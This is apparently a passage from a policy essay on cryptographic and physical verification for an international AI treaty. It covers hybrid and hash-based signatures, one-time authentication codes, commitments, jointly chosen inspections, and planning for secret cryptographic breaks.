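Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has secretly broken any one of three schemes. If the three chances are independent, the chance that it has broken all of them is:

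0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percent

That is 1 in 8,000. Now add a 2 percent chance that a single discovery or flaw defeats all three together:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201, or about 2 percent

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so a fourth scheme would hardly reduce the risk unless it were unaffected by that cause. Designers therefore gain more by removing what the schemes share than by adding signatures.

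| What the schemes share | How it could defeat all of them | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A hash function | A collision moves every signature to another record. | Use a different hash function for each signature. |
| A random number generator | Predictable numbers reveal every private key. | Use generators from different suppliers. |
| A chip | A thief who opens it can copy every key. | Keep the keys in separate devices. |
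| A mathematical problem | One discovery solves it for every scheme. | Choose schemes based on different problems. |

The last row applies to some obvious combinations. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves, and two lattice schemes could fail together. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said its November results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Bindel and colleagues allow a hybrid's components to rest on the same problem, so a product labeled "hybrid" does not necessarily combine schemes based on different problems.

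Designers who combine signature schemes can easily overlook a hash function that the schemes share. IETF's *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* combines ML-DSA with an older scheme for operators who want extra protection against "breaks or catastrophic bugs". A companion draft, IETF's *Composite ML-DSA CMS* (2026), explains that the combination works only in "pre-hash" mode, hashing the message before signing. If both components sign that one hash, a prover that can find collisions in the hash function can cheat without breaking either scheme.

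The 5 percent figure may also be too low for a new scheme. Bindel and colleagues cite research finding that, in NIST's competition to choose quantum-resistant standards, attacks published by 2023 had broken 48 percent of the first-round proposals and 36 percent of those that advanced to the second round. The resulting standards have survived more scrutiny than the average proposal, but only from people who publish their findings.

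The verifier must also require every signature. In a stripping attack, a forger removes the signature it cannot forge and submits the record to a verifier that accepts the other one alone. This can happen wherever software makes exceptions for older equipment. Suppose state B requires two signatures from new chips but still accepts one from old chips. State A, having broken the older scheme, could present a new chip's log as an old chip's. If the words "this record needs two signatures" were signed along with the record, removing a signature would leave evidence, but B would have to check for those words. A stronger design makes each signature invalid on its own. B could also register each key for hybrid use only, but it would then depend on the certificates that record this restriction.

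Cryptographers disagree about whether hybrids are worth the trouble. In June 2026 an IETF working group was voting on whether to endorse ML-KEM for web connections without the elliptic-curve layer that usually accompanies it. A supporter argued that no known attack used ML-KEM's particular lattice structure to do better than general methods. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein replied in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, that a paper from that February claimed to have found such an attack, which saved a few bits of work. His larger objection was that counting only known attacks ignores those that others may find first. He added that most ML-KEM libraries had needed repairs for a flaw that leaked secrets through the time their calculations took.

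Bernstein's argument is even stronger for a treaty, because the verifier has to guard against attacks that nobody has published. But the older layer he wanted to keep was an elliptic curve, and by December such curves were considered the most likely subject of the private discoveries. If 256-bit curves are weak, a hybrid that pairs one with ML-DSA relies on ML-DSA for almost all of its security. Hybrids also add code, and a bug in any component can make the verifier reject genuine logs.

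### Hash-based signatures

One way to diversify is to sign using only a hash function. To sign one bit, the signer picks two secret random numbers in advance and publishes the hash of each. The signer then reveals the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1, and the verifier checks that the revealed number hashes to the published value. Signing a record's 256-bit fingerprint takes 512 secret numbers. Each set can safely sign only one record, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers, which a forger could combine with those from the first to sign a different record.

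SLH-DSA, one of the two signature standards that the US government approved in August 2024, refines this idea and arranges an enormous number of such keys in a tree of hashes. The value at the top serves as the public key. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, compared with 64 for a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature. If 200,000 chips each signed one log an hour, their signatures would total about 14 terabytes a year, which is inexpensive to store.

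A verification regime already depends on hash functions for its commitments, so these signatures add no new mathematical assumption. The lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Justin Drake, a researcher for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, said the attack vindicated plans to rely on hashes alone, The Block reported. For a treaty, however, using a single hash function for both signatures and commitments would create another common cause of failure. The prover could instead commit to each record with two unrelated hash functions, so that any substitute record would have to match both hashes.

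The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, also encouraged "hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematical foundations" and systems in which operators can quickly replace individual schemes, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the group advised organisations to use the highest security level each application can support, and NIST to prioritise standardising more varied designs.

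Higher security levels mainly guard against gradual erosion. Bernstein cites a 2010 proposal whose dimension-256 lattices would supposedly take about 2^150 operations to break. Each paper in a long series removed a few bits from that estimate, and designers had to move to much larger lattices. A wide margin holds out longer against such progress but may not survive a sudden new idea.

### Authentication that computing power cannot defeat

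Some methods remain secure against a rival with unlimited computers, because the information needed for a forgery is missing from everything the rival can see. One of them is the one-time authentication code. The verifier and its recording device share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, and the device attaches this tag to a reading *m*, where *p* is a public prime:

*t* = *am* + *b* (mod *p*)

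With *p* = 101, *a* = 23 and *b* = 58, a reading of 40 gets the tag 69, because 23 × 40 + 58 = 978, which leaves a remainder of 69 when divided by 101. To change the reading to 41, a forger needs the tag 69 + *a*. The forger has seen the reading 40 and its tag 69, but each of the 101 possible values of *a* fits that pair for some *b*. The forger can therefore only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. With a prime of about 2^128, the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

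For a longer record, the device divides the data into *L* blocks and multiplies each block by a successive power of *a*. The chance of a forgery rises to at most *L*/*p*. A gigabyte contains 2^26 blocks of 16 bytes, so the chance is at most 2^26/2^128, or 2^−102.

The difficulty is supplying the keys. The device can reuse *a*, but it needs a new *b* for each record. If the device above also tagged a reading of 43 with the same *b*, the tag would be 37. Subtracting one tag from the other would cancel *b* and reveal *a*. With 16-byte keys, 200,000 devices that each send one record an hour need about 28 gigabytes of new keys a year. That fits on a memory card, but couriers must deliver it without anyone copying it. The keys must also come from a physical source, since someone might be able to predict a software generator's output.

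These codes suit a meter or network tap that the verifier owns. They cannot settle a dispute before a third party, because the verifier shares the key and could forge records itself, as the engineers of the treaty sensors found. They also fail if the host extracts the key from the device. Parties could attach both a tag and a hybrid signature to each reading. The tag would protect the verifier even if every signature scheme failed, and the signature would let other states check the reading.

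### Commitments that nobody can alter

A commitment can likewise bind a prover that has unlimited computing power. Using the prime 11 and the public numbers 2 and 3, a prover commits to the number *m* by picking a random *r* and publishing two remainders:

2^*r* (mod 11) and 2^*m* × 3^*r* (mod 11)

If *m* is 6 and *r* is 4, the commitment is (5, 3). Among the values of *r* from 0 to 9, only 4 gives 5, and with *r* fixed, only *m* = 6 gives 3. The prover can therefore open the commitment in only one way, whatever it can compute.

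The second remainder alone would be a Pedersen commitment. A prover that knew that 3 is the remainder of 2^8 could open it as 0 instead, with *r* = 1. The first remainder prevents this, but anyone who can work backwards from 5 to 4 can use it to find what the prover committed to. Nobody is publicly known to be able to do that with large numbers, but a state with a secret method might be able to.

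No commitment of this kind can both hide a record and prevent its substitution if the other side has unlimited computing power. If only one record fits the commitment, the verifier can try all records until it finds the right one. If every record fits, the prover can find a way to open the commitment to a different record. The verifier will want the first kind and the prover the second. A leaked secret can harm the prover decades later, whereas a prover that wants to substitute a record needs its break before it opens the commitment.

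Size is another obstacle. A short fingerprint must match many records, so a commitment that allows only one has to be at least as long as the record. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, that is two terabytes. Handing over an encrypted copy would give the model to a rival that can break the encryption. Commitments of this type are therefore practical for short items, such as a declared total or a random number. The parties could commit to full records physically, by keeping a copy on write-once storage in a jointly guarded vault at the data centre.

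### Choosing inspections together

The two sides can jointly choose which chips to inspect, since if one side chooses alone, the other may predict or dispute the choice. If there are 200,000 chips, numbered from 0 to 199,999, each side picks a number in that range, and they add the two numbers and divide by 200,000. The remainder is the number of the chip to inspect. Every chip is equally likely to be chosen as long as at least one side picks at random and neither side's number can depend on the other's.

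Whoever reveals its number last could choose the result, so both sides commit to their numbers before revealing them. Suppose A has diverted the chips numbered below 20,000 and has prepared a commitment that it can open as either 81,530 or 181,530. B opens its commitment first, revealing 126,204. A's first number would select chip 7,734, which A has diverted. Its second would select chip 107,734, which is doing permitted work, so A reveals the second. The two possible results are always 100,000 apart, so at least one is safe for A. In the earlier example, 30 random checks had a 96 percent chance of catching this diversion. If A can open its commitment two ways in every draw, that chance falls to zero, even though every signature and log is genuine.

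A could do the same if it could read B's commitment before making its own, or blame a technical fault and ask for a new draw whenever it disliked the result. The agreement could provide that a side that fails to open its commitment loses its say in that draw. Since the numbers are short, the two sides could use the commitment that nobody can alter, but this would not stop A from reading B's number. Two delegations in one room could avoid the problem by exchanging sealed envelopes or using a lottery drum that both have inspected. They should draw only after the prover has committed to its records, so that the prover cannot tailor them to the result.

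### Evidence that does not pass through cryptography

Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical signs. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had identical first stages, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts. American inspectors also spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. An AI model's weights give no outward sign of what the model will do, so physical evidence about AI has to come from the chips, cables, power supply and staff.

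The verifier's own recording device can protect against swapped records if it keeps the data itself and not only a hash, because the device would then hold the original. It could store one second of traffic at random moments. On a link carrying 400 gigabits per second, each sample would take up 50 gigabytes, so 30 a day would come to 1.5 terabytes. The device would stay in the prover's building, and its contents would go only to the isolated auditing room. The prover might still tamper with the device, so both sides would have to guard it.

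Equipment from two makers makes tampering harder. Cankaya would ideally build each network tap from several simple devices with separate supply chains. The devices would compute the same hashes and check one another. Like the three sets of auditing computers, they guard against a backdoor but not a collision. Cankaya also points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the system, but would have to get past every layer of the real one at the same time and never be caught.

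Two kinds of evidence are independent only if no single break, accomplice or false statement can corrupt both. A power meter is not independent of the chip logs if it sends its readings over a network with the same signature scheme, because a forger can then change both. Even a perfect reading is of little use until someone compares it with the declared work, and that declaration may be false. Whistleblowing and interviews don't rely on cryptography, but both depend on the loyalty of the same employees. Baker and colleagues note that interviews also depend on how well accomplices can lie, and that third parties find it harder to verify what intelligence agencies report.

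An example with invented numbers shows how much such evidence is worth. Suppose three independent physical checks would miss a diversion with probabilities of 50, 60 and 70 percent. They would all miss it 21 percent of the time:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

None of the physical checks is impressive alone, but together they can lower B's suspicion of A further than cryptographic checks can. In the earlier calculation, that suspicion began at 20 percent. If B thought 5 percent of cheats held a break, cryptographic checks could not lower it below 1.2 percent, but clean results from the physical checks would bring it down to about 0.3 percent. If a rumour then convinced B that half of all cheats held a break, its estimate would rise to 2.6 percent, compared with 11 percent without the physical checks. B could therefore stay in an agreement that it would otherwise have left, provided that honest states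 rarely fail the physical checks.

### Old records and new algorithms

Parties should keep raw records for years, because later methods may expose a forgery that today's cannot. Stevens's program found the collision in Flame's certificate by examining the certificate alone. An informant may also reveal which month's logs to examine. If a hidden violation has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year, keeping the records for ten years gives about a 40 percent chance of exposing it. However, longer storage gives spies more time to steal the records.

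Before a hash function or signature scheme becomes unsafe, the parties can protect the archive by rehashing and re-signing all of it with newer schemes. This prevents later tampering, but it also gives any forgery already in the archive a valid new signature. The parties should therefore record when each item entered the archive and which schemes protected it then.

Replacing algorithms on a schedule limits how long a break is useful. Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance each year of secretly breaking a particular scheme. The chance that it has done so is about 33 percent after 20 years, but only about 10 percent after five. These figures overstate the benefit of replacement, because the rival may have started work on the successor years earlier, and a newer scheme has withstood fewer attempts to break it. It is safer to add the new signature to the old ones first, and remove the oldest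 only after the new one has been in public use for some time.

Such changes are slow even within one country. US agencies have until the end of 2031 to adopt quantum-resistant signatures on their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk. The work is slow partly because applications and devices often come with their own cryptography, so organisations must update many separate implementations. Root certificates are also often valid for 20 years or more, according to Bindel and colleagues. An AI agreement could avoid some of the delay by putting the signing keys in a separate module that technicians can remove without removing the AI chip.

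The update itself needs protection. If a device accepts any new algorithm that has a valid signature under the old scheme, whoever has broken that scheme can install any algorithm it chooses. Inspectors from both sides could install updates in person, or the device could hold a hash-based key that it uses only to check updates.

Public challenges can shorten a secret lead. The parties could publish weakened versions of their schemes, graded by strength, and offer prizes for breaking them, so that outsiders could see attacks approaching the full version. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more. An unclaimed prize is only weak evidence of safety, though, because a state whose break lets it hide a training run would gain far more from keeping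 quiet than from claiming the prize.

### When someone suspects a break

Most alarms about broken cryptography will be false. On 3 August 2026, Daniel Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, submitted a paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices. By 15 August, *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reported that the paper had critical errors. A treaty that suspended lattice signatures when the paper appeared would have done so unnecessarily.

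The November disclosure shows the value of preparation. Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers before the release, so the review group could publish an assessment the same day. But rumours had already spread. On 26 November, Nature speculated about a devastating breakthrough, and the group then announced that a statement was coming but did not say what it was about. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, wishes everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". A treaty partner could not wait, because it would have to decide each day whether to accept the logs it received.

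Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like. The parties would also need the agreed series of investigations that Cankaya leaves open. For a suspected break, the steps might be:

1. Any party may report a suspicion confidentially, without proof and without accusing anyone.
2. All parties immediately preserve their raw records and commit to them again with a second hash function.
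3. The verifiers increase physical checks for a fixed period and begin to require a signature from a spare scheme already installed in the devices.
4. A standing panel of cryptographers from several countries examines the claim by a deadline.
5. If the panel confirms a break or cannot decide, the spare scheme replaces the old one, and the parties re-examine old records using physical evidence.

The third step lets the agreement continue while the panel works. It also makes a false rumour less useful to a state that wants an excuse to leave. The fourth step is risky because a panel member who learns how a break works could tell a government that does not have it. The panel might therefore ask the discoverer to demonstrate the break on a fresh key without revealing the method.

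### Planning for the worst

A designer can defend all these precautions by arguing that a hostile state will look for the weakest part of the system and hide what it finds. Cankaya's worst-case assumptions about the prover reflect this reasoning. On this view, if a verifier prepares only for likely attacks, the state has more reason to try others.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear weapons expert Ankit Panda and his co-author James McKeon make "avoiding worst-case thinking and planning" the first principle of good verification (Panda 2026). The essay acknowledges that governments find it harder to set aside the worst case as the stakes rise, and that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But it argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. A government that insists on ruling out every conceivable way to cheat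 may get no agreement, which would leave it with no inspectors, no logs and no limit on its rival.

The 1963 test-ban talks support this warning, since the two sides failed to agree on inspections and went on testing underground for decades. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a possible cycle in which measures that protect secrets leave some doubt, domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more assurance, and providing it exposes more secrets. Such opponents would find the possibility of a secret break useful because nobody can disprove it.

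The two positions conflict less once we consider how much each precaution reveals. Hybrid signatures, a second hash function and a jointly run lottery reveal nothing about either side's AI work, so the parties have little reason not to plan for the worst and use them. Inspections and raw recordings do expose secrets, so their number should depend on how much cheating the agreement can tolerate.

### How much cheating is tolerable

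According to Panda, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect in time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material that a state could turn into weapons. It doesn't try to account for every gram. Cankaya similarly wants any evasion to be either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential", but leaves open how small that is.

Suppose the parties decide that a secret training run matters once it reaches 10^26 operations. At the chip speed and efficiency used earlier, it would take about 2.9 million chip-days. State A could use 20,000 of its 200,000 chips for 145 days or 2,000 chips for about four years. B's inspectors visit randomly chosen chips without warning and carry the contents of their memory to the auditing room themselves, so that A cannot substitute a false record. About 75 visits a year would give B a 95 percent chance of catching either run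 before it ended. If A uses fewer chips, each visit is less likely to find one of them, but the run lasts longer, so B makes more visits.

That number of visits does not depend on any signature or commitment, and is small enough that a rival might accept it. If the parties would tolerate only a tenth as much secret computing, B would need about 750 visits. The calculation assumes that A cannot clear a chip's memory while the inspectors are on their way. Permanent recorders would help to prevent such clearing. The parties would also have to lower the limit on secret computing if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

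A heavy enough penalty can deter A even if B is not certain to catch it. Under a rule that Cankaya takes from research on covert adversaries, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If A would lose ten times what it hoped to gain, a detection chance above 10 percent is enough. But A will act on its own estimate of that chance, and a state confident in its secret break may think the records are very unlikely to expose it. It would still have to worry about inspectors, informants and intelligence sources whose abilities it doesn't know.

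Some rules leave much less room for tolerance. Cankaya regards the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as an influence campaign, as the hardest violation to detect. It may need only a few chips for a short time, too little for power meters or 75 visits a year to reveal. Verifying a ban on such use would depend mainly on cryptographic records, so a secret break would do more damage to that ban than to a limit on large training runs.
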